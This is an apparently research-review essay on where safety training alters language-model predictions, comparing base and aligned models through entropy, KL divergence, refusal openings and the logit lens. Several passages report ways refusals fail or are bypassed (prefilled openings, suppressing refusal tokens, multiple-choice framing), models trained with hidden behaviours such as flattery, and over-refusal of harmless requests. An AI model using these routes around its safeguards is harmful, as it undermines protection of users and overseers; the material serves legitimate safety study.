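Refusals are easier to study than opinions, because a model that declines a harmful request usually does so in its first few words. Several groups have measured how confident aligned models are when they refuse, and most results show high confidence. These results don't establish whether safety training acts where the base model was uncertain, because the base model could have been unsure at the same position or just as confident in a different token.

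Indirect evidence suggests that base models are often unsure at the opening words of a response, where ordinary safety training has most of its effect. Further into a harmful answer, safety training often leaves the base model's predictions unchanged.

### Settled, overturned and shared predictions

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and the next token could be "I", "The", "To" or "Sure". Only "I" leads to a refusal. If the aligned model is almost certain of its next token, there are three possibilities for the base model.

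- The prediction is *settled* if the base model was unsure and alignment made one token the clear favourite.
- The prediction is *overturned* if the base model was confident in one token and the aligned model is confident in another.
- The prediction is *shared* if both models are confident in the same token and that token continues a harmful answer.

The table gives an example of each, with probabilities in the order "I", "The", "To", "Sure".

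| Prediction | Base model | Aligned model | Base entropy | Aligned entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | (0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20) | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.37 | 0.17 | 1.04 |
| Overturned | (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97) | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 4.39 |
| Shared | (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97) | (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The aligned model's entropy is the same in every row, so it can't be used to distinguish the three predictions. Searching for high base entropy would find only the settled prediction, while searching for high divergence would also find the overturned one. Neither search would find the shared prediction, which may be the most dangerous because training has left a harmful continuation in place.

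Other kinds of training do overturn confident predictions, as DAPO did in mathematics. For safety training, it is hard to find out how common each type of change is.

### The opening words of a response

The best-known evidence on where safety training acts comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They generated a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful instructions, using a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then ran Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and the chat version of each over these answers. In both pairs, the KL divergence of the chat model from the base model was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

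They also tested how much of a refusal the base model could produce by itself. They started its response with a typical refusal phrase, let it write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful.

| Forced opening | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
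| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a forced opening, the chat versions gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time. A base model that starts with "I apologize, but I cannot" is therefore about as safe as an aligned one. It has seen many refusals in ordinary text and continues this opening as those refusals usually continue. Safety training could get most of its effect by making such openings more likely, without changing how the model continues them.

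However, a single token doesn't always determine whether the model refuses. After "I apologize", about one answer in seven was still harmful, and adding "but I cannot" removed most of those.

Because the researchers supplied the opening, the experiment doesn't show how likely the base model was to choose it, but the figures set a rough limit. Suppose the base model opens with "I cannot", or something equally effective, with probability $s$. If every other opening led to a harmful answer, the harmful share would be $1-s+0.164s$ for Llama-2-7B. This reaches the observed 68.6% only if $s$ is at most about 38%. The same calculation gives about 16% for Gemma-7B. On average, then, neither base model was confident in refusing, so the chat versions' confident refusals are new. They could be either settled or overturned predictions.

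After the opening, the low divergence means that the two models predict nearly the same tokens. Divergence would also be low if both were equally unsure, so not all of these positions are ones where both models expect a particular token. But Lyu and colleagues tested autoregressive consistency and found that, past the opening of a harmful answer, the next token tends to be fairly predictable for a base model. Both models therefore probably expect the same harmful continuation at many of these positions, so an aligned model that gets past the opening without refusing may well go on to give a harmful answer.

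To find such positions, researchers have to let the aligned model continue partly written answers and judge what it produces, because they can't find them by searching for uncertainty or disagreement.

### How confident aligned models are when they refuse

Refusals are highly repetitive. In the same study, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals of 50 other harmful requests. All of them began with the token "I", followed by "cannot fulfill" in 96% of cases and "apologize" in 4%.

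Gu and colleagues give two reasons for this uniformity. The people who write example refusals tend to use the same few phrases, and a refusal earns a high reward whatever the request was about. The model can therefore learn one opening for all harmful requests.

Counting how often refusals open with the same word gives only a rough measure of confidence. Under greedy decoding, a model would begin every refusal with "I" even if it gave that token a probability of only 40% and spread the rest over many others, so measuring confidence requires the token probabilities.

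In *SAFETY INSTINCTS*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the average entropy per token of safe and harmful responses that four aligned models gave to 1,000 prompts designed to get around their safety training.

| Aligned model | Safe responses | Harmful responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 |
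| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 |

The safe responses had lower entropy than the harmful ones in every model, though the two groups overlapped. For Llama-3.1-8B, at the entropy cut-off that best separates the groups, the share of responses below the cut-off was 57 percentage points higher for safe responses than for harmful ones. For Llama-3.2-3B, the difference was 30 points. Entropy was low from the start of a refusal and stayed low. It was lowest on words that describe the risk and highest on words that signal a willingness to help.

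Shen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that aligned models "know" when to refuse. A simpler explanation is that refusals are formulaic. An average over a whole response mostly reflects how predictable its wording is, and a stock paragraph about safety guidelines is more predictable than detailed instructions for an unusual task. The prompts that succeeded may also have been stranger than those that failed, which would raise the entropy of the responses to them.

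Whatever the cause, the connection was strong enough to use in training. Shen and colleagues rewarded each model for low entropy in its own responses, using 15,000 prompts and no safety labels. The share of such prompts that Llama-3.1-8B resisted rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. Rewarding confidence made the model safer because its most confident responses were mostly refusals.

The same reward might have the opposite effect on a base model. If a base model is most confident when it complies, rewarding confidence should make it comply more. Testing this on a base model would provide evidence about $H_B$, whereas the published experiment starts from models that had already learned to refuse.

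Kim and Kim (2026) come closer to separating confidence from safety in *Refuse without Refusal*. They fine-tuned base models on about 1,000 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only how the responses to the harmful requests were written. Some gave a stock refusal followed by reasons, and others gave only the reasons. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied afterwards.

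| Requests | Stock refusal and reasons | Reasons alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (AdvBench) | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) | 2% | 6% |
| Harmless but risky-sounding (XSTest) | 39% | 71% |
| Harmless but risky-sounding (OKTest) | 41% | 60% |

The model trained on stock refusals had lower first-token entropy on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sounded risky, such as how to blow up a balloon. It refused many of the harmless ones. The model trained on reasons alone was less certain about its first token but nearly as safe. Much of an aligned model's confidence at the first token therefore comes from having learned a fixed phrase, and a model can be safe without that confidence.

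The effect also occurs when the repeated phrase isn't a refusal. When every list of reasons began with "Thank you for asking!", compliance with the XSTest requests was 44%. Varying the wording of the refusal raised compliance to 55%, still below the 71% for reasons alone. A repeated opening seems to make the response depend on surface features of the request, and low first-token entropy may be a result of this.

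### Was the base model unsure?

All of these measurements come from models that have already had safety training. To tell whether that training settled an uncertain prediction or overturned a confident one, we would need the base model's entropy at the first few tokens of its response to the same harmful requests. None of these studies reports that entropy for the original base models, so the evidence on this point is indirect.

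The best evidence comes from the nudging experiments of Fei and colleagues, where a small aligned model adds words only when the large base model is unsure. On safety-critical prompts, GPT-4o rated the nudged base models about as highly as fully aligned models, and safer than the base models alone. If a base model had been confident in complying from its first word onwards, the small model could not have started a refusal. The base model must therefore often have been unsure at or near the start. A few inserted words would have been enough, since the base model tends to continue a refusal once it has begun.

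This suggests that many refusals are settled predictions, but it doesn't show that the base model was unsure whether to help. At the thresholds used for the main benchmarks, insertions could occur only where no token had a probability above 0.4 for Llama-2, or above 0.3 for Gemma-2 and OLMo. The entropy at an insertion was therefore at least 1.05 nats for Llama-2 and 1.31 for the others. An even choice between refusing and complying accounts for only 0.69 nats, so at least part of the uncertainty was about something else, such as how to phrase the opening or what kind of document the text was.

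The share of harmful answers gives a second limit. Llama-2-7B answered harmfully 68.6% of the time, and Gemma-7B 85.4%. The average entropy of the outcome, harmful or not, is highest if a base model has the same chance of answering harmfully on every request. That maximum is 0.62 nats for Llama-2-7B and 0.42 for Gemma-7B. The entropy is zero if the model always answers some requests harmfully and never answers the others harmfully. The overall percentages don't show which case is closer to the truth.

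Lyu and colleagues measured low probabilities for the openings of both refusals and harmful answers. This also fits a base model that spreads its probability over many openings, but the model could instead be confident in a third opening.

Safety training is strong enough to overturn a confident prediction. The share of harmless answers rose from 14.6% for the Gemma-7B base model to 97.9% for its chat version. If every request had the same chance of a harmless answer, the odds of one would have risen by a factor of about 270, or $e^{5.6}$. Reversing the confident prediction in the earlier four-token example takes a factor of only 48, or $e^{3.87}$, so a 270-fold change concentrated at one token could reverse a 96% preference for complying. How often training had to do this depends on how many harmful requests the base model was that confident about complying with.

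A direct measurement would take little compute. Reading the base model's distribution over the first token takes one run per request, or 330 runs for the set Qi and colleagues used. Sampling perhaps 100 full responses to each request would then show how often the base model refuses it. The clearest examples of overturned predictions would be requests that the base model almost never refuses and answers with a confident opening. Requests that a large aligned model refuses but a nudged base model answers are also candidates, because nudging fails where the base model is confident.

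### Boosting and suppressing safety tokens

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with its aligned version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to find the tokens that safety training favours. They did not examine how confident either model was.

1. The aligned model responded safely to harmful questions.
2. Both models computed their next-token distributions at every position of these responses.
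3. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers subtracted the base model's probability from the aligned model's and averaged the difference over all positions.
4. They called the 50 tokens with the largest average increase "safety tokens".

The top ten were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". The average favours common tokens, which is probably why a comma ranks third.

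They then changed the probabilities of these tokens while a model responded to a different set of harmful prompts. To boost a token, they added 5 to its logit at every step. To suppress it, they made its logit so low that the model could never choose it. As a control, they did the same with random tokens.

| Intervention | Harmful answers, 50 safety tokens | Harmful answers, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
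| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Boosted | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Suppressed | 41.5% | 34.0% |

It isn't entirely clear which model this was. Wang and colleagues call it Qwen2.5-7B, their name for the base model, but interpret the result as describing the safety-aligned model.

Boosting nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the boost was large enough to overturn many confident predictions as well as settle uncertain ones. Adding 5 to a logit multiplies a token's odds by about 148, which would raise B from 2% to 75% at the confident position in the four-token example. The result therefore doesn't show that the model was unsure at the positions that decided whether an answer was harmful. Repeating the experiment with smaller boosts would help to separate these two effects. If adding 1 had nearly the same effect as adding 5, the model must have been unsure at most of those positions.

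The control is weaker than it looks because most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare, and a token with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing would still have only about a one-in-7,000 chance after the boost. Boosting 50 common words unrelated to refusal would be a fairer comparison.

Suppression had a much smaller effect, an increase of 8 points. Even without "I", "cannot" or a comma, the model avoided a harmful answer more than half the time. The small increase suggests that the model had other ways to decline, or that its answers without these tokens were too poor to be harmful. Wang and colleagues instead conclude that safety relies on a limited set of tokens.

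Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, applied a similar idea to training. They made a "teacher" by altering a model's inner activations so that it refused everything, then selected the 50 tokens that the alteration most consistently promoted. They trained the original model to learn from the teacher on 100 harmful prompts, with a loss that covered only those 50 tokens. The average rate of harmful answers over seven benchmarks fell from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 2.87% to 0.91% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but only from 3.75% to 3.54% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

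Changing the probabilities of a few words can make already aligned Qwen models safer. But the method only restricts which words the loss covers, not the positions where their probabilities change. The same word can be uncertain in one response and nearly certain in another, so a list of safety tokens doesn't show whether the changes settled uncertain predictions or overturned confident ones.

### Where reasoning models decide to refuse

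Reasoning models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the decision to refuse can come before the answer begins. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open models on 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. They generated five chains of reasoning per prompt and five answers per chain. A grader scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Scores varied much less among answers that followed the same reasoning than among answers to the same prompt that followed different reasoning, so the reasoning often decided the outcome.

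To find where in the reasoning the outcome became fixed, the researchers resampled the rest of the response from the end of each sentence. They used prompts that had produced both refusals and compliance, depending on the reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned from the responses of a larger reasoning model, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developers trained it to reason about safety policies, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

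Very similar first sentences could lead to very different outcomes. On a request about identity theft, the compliance score averaged 0.98 over 15 continuations when the reasoning began by "trying to figure out how someone might commit" the crime, and 0.00 when it began by noting that "someone is asking me how to commit" it. A second model distilled from the same teacher scored 1.00 and 0.13 after the same two sentences.

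On prompts like this one, the reasoning model can't have been certain throughout the first sentence. The researchers chose prompts where the scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.43. If every answer scored either 0 or 1, each outcome had at least a 24% chance, so the outcome's entropy was at least 0.56 nats. Where the first sentence fixes the outcome, its tokens must have at least that much entropy in total. Spread evenly over 20 tokens, that would be less than 0.03 nats each, far below any threshold discussed so far. But most of it probably falls on a few words, such as the choice between "I'm" and "someone".

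Two things limit how far this result applies to alignment. First, the choice of prompts guaranteed an uncertain outcome, and on many other prompts the models refused every time. Second, the uncertainty was measured in the finished reasoning model. The base model in this example, Llama-3.1-8B, may have been more or less certain at the same words.

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, treat low entropy, rather than high, as the sign of an important moment, because they interpret a drop in entropy during reasoning as a point where the model commits to a course. As evidence, they report that entropy averaged 1.296 just before passages in which the model questioned whether a request was acceptable, compared with 1.473 before other passages. Such questions were common in reasoning that ended safely and almost absent from reasoning that ended in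 harmful answers.

The difference is small, and both averages are higher than the entropy of an even choice between two tokens, so the model was far from certain in either case. The lower average might mean only that a question beginning with "Wait" is a little easier to predict than other kinds of passage.

Kim and colleagues used this idea in a method that inserts a safety reminder at the end of a line when entropy falls below a threshold. With it, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's share of safe responses rose from 53% to 90% on one set of harmful prompts and from 45% to 90.5% on another. Nudging intervenes when entropy is high instead, and it also makes models safer. Both could work mainly because of what they insert. A safety reminder may help at almost any point before the model answers, so its success is weak evidence that low entropy marks the point of decision.

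### Safety training that changes more than the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the concentration of changes in the opening tokens to the way developers usually train for safety. People who write example refusals put the refusal first and don't naturally write ones that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In RLHF, the model learns from its own responses. Once these reliably open with a refusal, the later parts of harmful answers no longer appear in training, so training gives no signal to change the model's predictions there.

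To correct this, they trained on examples that begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal. The aligned model then diverged from the base model further into harmful answers. Where both models had been confident in the same harmful continuation, this training changes the aligned model's prediction. It is the clearest case in which safety training should change confident predictions, because it deliberately targets text that the base model would have continued. Searching harmful answers for tokens where the base model has high entropy would tend to miss these changes.

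More recent work shows that the pattern at the opening also depends on which words appear there. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with the same model given an instruction to refuse in its prompt. On 500 responses to harmful requests that the model wrote without the instruction, the divergence between the two peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after about the thirtieth. It was especially high at "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and at formatting marks such as the double asterisks used for bold. These tokens tend to come early, but the divergence at them was higher than their positions alone would predict.

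Both copies have the same weights, so this shows the effect of an instruction rather than of training. The model had also already been through post-training. Still, the result shows that a push towards refusal conflicts most with the model's existing predictions at words like "Sure". We can't tell from the divergence whether the model was confident in "Sure" or only slightly preferred it.

Fu and colleagues then trained the model to match its instructed copy's distribution at every token of its own responses. The model's average rate of harmful answers fell from 65.9% to 15.4%, compared with 19.0% after SFT on its own safe responses. SFT also left the model further from the instructed copy across the whole response, including the opening. Matching distributions has most effect where the model and its instructed copy disagree, whereas SFT gives every token the same weight in the loss.

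In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report safety training that affects much more of the response. They trained reasoning models with separate rewards for recognising harmful intent in the reasoning, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering useful alternatives. The trained model's KL divergence from the original stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts but stayed low on general prompts. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. Whether safety training concentrates its changes at the start of the response therefore depends on the training method.

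Some of this lasting divergence may come from style. Before the reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues taught the model to assess a request, identify its intent, explain the problem, refuse and suggest an alternative. The original model would rarely write in this format, so it would predict such text poorly even at tokens that don't affect safety. The original is also a reasoning model that hasn't had safety training, not a base model.

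If training changes only the opening of a response, the base model's uncertainty needs to identify just a few changed positions, and nudging suggests that it often would. Training that affects the whole response changes predictions at many more positions, which the evidence from nudging doesn't cover. Researchers could check whether training settled uncertain predictions or overturned confident ones there by calculating the original model's entropy at each position from the same runs that gave the divergence.

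## What KL divergence and the logit lens show that entropy does not

Entropy, divergence and the logit lens show different things and require different access to the models. The table compares them at the confident, changed position in the four-token example, where the base model gives A 96% and the aligned model gives B 96%.

| Measure | Needs | Question it answers | What it misses | At the confident, changed position |
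|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's entropy | Output probabilities of the base model | Where is a change likely? | Whether anything changed, and confident predictions that training overturned | 0.21 nats, so a search for uncertainty skips it |
| KL or JS divergence | Output probabilities of both models on the same text | How much did the prediction change? | Whether the change matters, and how the model arrived at it | KL 3.64 and JS 0.58, the largest change in the example |
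| Logit lens | The model's weights, or both models' weights for a comparison | At what depth does the prediction form? | Whether the model uses the information that the lens reads | Could show whether A led in the aligned model's middle layers |

A high divergence is not always a sign of an important change, and a low one can hide a change that matters for safety.

### How divergence can mislead

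The direction of the KL divergence affects which changes look large. Suppose training removes tokens that had a total probability of $m$ under the base model and scales up the rest in proportion. The KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model is then $-\ln(1-m)$, which is only 0.05 nats for a harmful token that had a probability of 5% and 0.69 nats for one that had 50%. In the other direction, the divergence grows without bound as the aligned model's probability for the removed tokens approaches zero. Safety training both promotes and suppresses tokens, but the usual direction, aligned from base, is much more sensitive to unlikely tokens that training made likely than to tokens that it suppressed.

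Truncating distributions can also distort KL divergence. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), which tracks predictions through the layers of a model, keeps only the 256 most probable tokens at each layer. If a token is missing from one of the two lists it compares, the method gives it a probability of $10^{-9}$. Suppose one distribution gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the other gives it 0.00001, too low to make the list. The token should add 0.92 nats to the divergence, but with the substitute value it adds 1.84. Even with full distributions, some KL values for a Llama model in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) were not finite, so the analysis used ranks instead.

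Averaging divergence over positions can also hide where the change is. If 5 positions in a 300-token response have a divergence of 4 nats and the other 295 have 0.01, the average is 0.08 nats, and the 5 positions contribute 87% of the total. A response with 0.08 nats at every position would have the same average. In the earlier finding, the researchers could see that divergence on harmful answers peaks in the first few tokens only because they plotted it by position.

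The most serious problem is that harmless rewording can produce very large values. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested divergence as a way to discover how two models behave differently. They scored each position by dividing the KL divergence by the sum of the two models' entropies:

$$\text{score}=\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{H_1+H_2}$$

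Dividing by the entropies favours positions where both models are confident but disagree. In the four-token example, the confident change scores 8.7 and the uncertain change 0.54, so the ratio between them rises from less than 4 to 16. Using this score is therefore close to searching specifically for confident predictions that alignment overturned.

Kempf and colleagues ran it on responses to ordinary user prompts, then sampled 20 short continuations from each model at the highest-scoring positions. The continuations differed mainly in formatting and minor wording. In one case, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were about to write a matrix. One version opened the formula with two dollar signs in all 20 samples, and the other with one in all 20. Each version gave its choice a probability close to 1, and the choice made no difference to the mathematics.

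A change at a confident position can be as trivial as one at an uncertain position. The comparison was between two finished assistants, not a base model and its aligned version, and ordinary prompts give few chances for safety differences to appear. But the comparison suggests that we would still need to sort overturned predictions by how each token affects the response.

### How the logit lens works

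The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. The logit lens relies on how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, builds up a prediction.

1. At each position, the model holds a long list of numbers called the hidden state.
2. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state.
3. After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get the logits, then applies the softmax.
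4. The logit lens applies the third step to the hidden state $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer $\ell$, ignoring all the layers in between.

$$p^{(\ell)}(\cdot\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens gives the model's actual next-token distribution at the last layer, and at earlier layers it estimates what the model would predict if it stopped there.

The estimate is often poor in early layers, because the final step is suited to hidden states in the format that the last layer produces. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in more than half the layers of two models, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had most recently read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some words over others. They measured this bias as the KL divergence between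 the model's average final prediction and the lens's average prediction, which was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. That is about 2.8 to 3.5 nats, nearly as large as the divergence at the confident, changed position. A researcher could easily mistake a bias of this size for a real change in the model's internal prediction.

Their solution, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer:

$$p^{(\ell)}_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

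The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ translate the hidden state into the last layer's format. Belrose and colleagues fit them by minimising the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction, without changing the model. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses in a 12-layer model. At the sixth layer, the tuned lens's top token was the correct next token 16.2% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the logit lens. At the last layer, both reached 39.0%.

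The tuned lens is useful for comparing a base model with its aligned version because a lens trained on one can be used on the other. Belrose and colleagues trained one lens on LLaMA-13B and another on Vicuna-13B, a chat model made from it. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the LLaMA lens worked as well on Vicuna's layers as Vicuna's own lens did. Researchers can therefore use the same lens for both models, so that differences in the readings don't come from differences between lenses.

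Even a well-fitted lens has limits in early layers, because the model has little information to predict from at that stage. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to four base models reading encyclopedia text. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in the language, such as "the" and "of". About 80% of those predictions changed by the last layer. So when a common word ranks first in an early layer, it is usually a default guess.

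The lens also shows only what information is readable at a layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, calls the lens correlational. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

### A contest that the final probabilities hide

The following example is invented. Suppose two aligned models, each with 32 layers, both end up at the confident, changed position with 0.02 for A and 0.96 for B. A lens might give these readings along the way:

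| After layer | First model: A | First model: B | Second model: A | Second model: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 24 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| 32 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

If C and D have 0.01 each at the end, the two models have the same final entropy and the same divergence from the base model. But in the first model, A, the base model's favourite, still leads halfway through the network and loses its lead only in the last quarter, while in the second, B is well ahead by the middle. The lens can suggest, but not prove, the hypothesis that A might win again if the first model's late layers did not have this effect on some unusual prompt.

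Real models do show late reversals. In one example from *Darkness Visible*, "moon" overtakes "planet" only in the second-to-last layer. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions. The valid answers, such as A, B, C and D, became the top-ranked predictions in roughly the first half of the model, and the later layers determined which one ranked first.

The depth at which a prediction settles is related to uncertainty, but too weakly for the two to be interchangeable. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) tested something close to this by correlating wrong answers with later settling. Predictions on hard questions tended to settle later, with 97% of the correlations positive, but 80% were below 0.3.

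### Lens studies of instructions and refusals

The best data on hidden competition come from Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*. Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts that each suggested a particular one-word answer, running each prompt with and without an instruction not to use that word. The model failed if its greedy response contained the forbidden word.

For 903 of the prompts, the model gave the expected word a probability of at least 0.8 before the instruction. The instruction overturned about half of these confident predictions, working on 465 and failing on 438. The logit lens showed almost no difference between successes and failures in layers 0 to 21. The two groups separated only in layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28 layers. In the successes, the forbidden word's probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell, ending at 0.22. In the failures,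 it kept rising and ended at 0.86.

Rana then tested whether these layers matter causally by copying hidden states from the normal run into the run with the instruction. At layers 20 to 27, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 in the successes and lowered it by up to 0.15 in the failures. Copying them at early layers had no effect.

This change came from an instruction to an aligned model, not from training, but it bears on what can be predicted from one model alone. Without the instruction, the model's average final probability was 0.93 on prompts where the instruction would succeed and 0.94 on prompts where it would fail, and the lens readings for the two groups were also nearly identical. Neither the model's confidence nor its inner layers showed in advance which predictions the instruction would overturn. If alignment training behaves the same way, applying the lens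 to the base model would add little to what entropy shows about where behaviour changes, and researchers would need the aligned model too.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) uses a tuned lens to study why two aligned models refuse some hazardous questions but answer the same questions in multiple-choice form. With the open-ended version, the probability of a refusal's first token grew gradually over many layers. With the multiple-choice version, an answer letter became the dominant prediction within a few middle layers, and the refusal token's probability stayed near zero throughout. In one of the models, disabling some of the components that promote the letter restored a little of the refusal token's probability, while disabling random components did not. The refusal apparently never formed in the multiple-choice format, so a confident answer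 letter doesn't mean that a refusal was overridden.

The logit lens has been less useful for finding unknown behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. An AI agent then tried to identify each behaviour by talking to the model, with or without an extra tool. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has another model write varied prompts for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. The logit lens helped little on any type of model.

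The tool read only one layer, on 50 fixed prompts, and reported only positions where that layer's prediction differed greatly from the final one. Such differences can also come from the faults Belrose and colleagues described, so some of the reported positions may have been noise. The result shows that it is hard to turn lens readings from one model into a correct hypothesis about its behaviour. Comparing them with readings at the same positions from the model it was trained from might work better, but the test did not do this.

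### Comparing hidden states directly

Researchers can also compare the two models' hidden states directly, without converting them into tokens. This can reveal a change on text where the outputs barely show it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and the model it started from on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one model's middle-layer hidden state from the other's and averaged the difference over the samples. They then converted each average difference into tokens, using the logit lens and a related method.

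The tokens often named the training topic, such as "Culinary" for one model trained on the baking facts. When the researchers added the difference to the model's hidden states during generation, the model wrote text resembling its training data. An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

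The base model's entropy could not reveal any of this, and comparing outputs can fail too. Kempf and colleagues examined a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. On the 57 prompts most likely to elicit this assumption, both the trained model and the original made it less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference. They suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed the trained behaviour.

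These traces may be much weaker in ordinary aligned models. Minder and colleagues attribute them to overfitting on very uniform data, and found that mixing general text into the training data mostly removed them. They warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for chat models.

Transferring hidden states from the aligned model into the base model tests which layers carry a change. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, did this one layer at a time with Llama-3.2-1B, using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Transfers in the middle layers most increased the base model's preference for the preferred responses, and a regression selected one of these layers. The evidence is weak. It comes from one pair of small models, and the regression coefficient is negative, so larger differences at that layer went with smaller gains. The paper also gives conflicting figures,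 about 15% and 98.6%, for how much of the variation the main components capture.

A more careful experiment suggests that it may be a mistake to look for a single place where alignment changes behaviour. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) ran five base models and their aligned versions until their top tokens first differed, then built hybrids that combined one model's earlier layers with the other's later layers. Replacing the base model's later layers with the aligned model's raised the aligned token relative to the base token by 0.76 logits when the earlier layers came from the base model, and by 2.44 when they came from the aligned model. The aligned token became the top choice in 22% and 51% of cases, respectively.

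Much of the later layers' effect therefore depends on information from the aligned model's earlier layers. A lens may show a change first appearing in the later layers even when the change depends on training throughout the network. Not all training produces this dependence. In a model fine-tuned for mathematics, the later layers had almost the same effect on mathematics prompts with either set of earlier layers (3.43 and 3.28 logits).

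### Using all three at the same positions

No published study appears to combine the base model's entropy, the divergence between the base and aligned models, and lens readings from both models at the same positions. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* calculates entropy, divergence and lens readings at every position, but its divergence is between layers of a single model.

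*The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) is the closest attempt, comparing six released base models with their instruction-tuned versions. At each layer, Zhou measured the KL divergence of the lens reading from the same model's final prediction. The aligned models stayed further from their final predictions until later in the network. To check that this wasn't a side effect of confidence, Zhou matched positions on final entropy, top-1 probability and the gap between the two leading tokens. After matching, the aligned models remained further from their final predictions than the base models in the late layers, by 0.43 nats with the logit lens and 0.76 with the tuned lens. So predictions with the same final entropy can form at different depths, as in the invented example.

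The result also depends on which model wrote the text. The matched difference was 0.55 nats on text from the aligned models but 0.03 nats on text from the base models (confidence interval −0.18 to 0.23), although the matching was less exact for the base models' text. The late settling may therefore occur mainly in assistant-style text.

Zhou also replaced part of the late layers in an aligned Gemma model with the base model's version. Automated judges preferred the unmodified model's responses in 94.7% of comparisons on assistant style and 93.3% on safety and format. Accuracy on academic questions fell slightly, from 51.7% to 48.3%. This suggests that the late layers matter more for the assistant's manner than for its knowledge, at least in this model.

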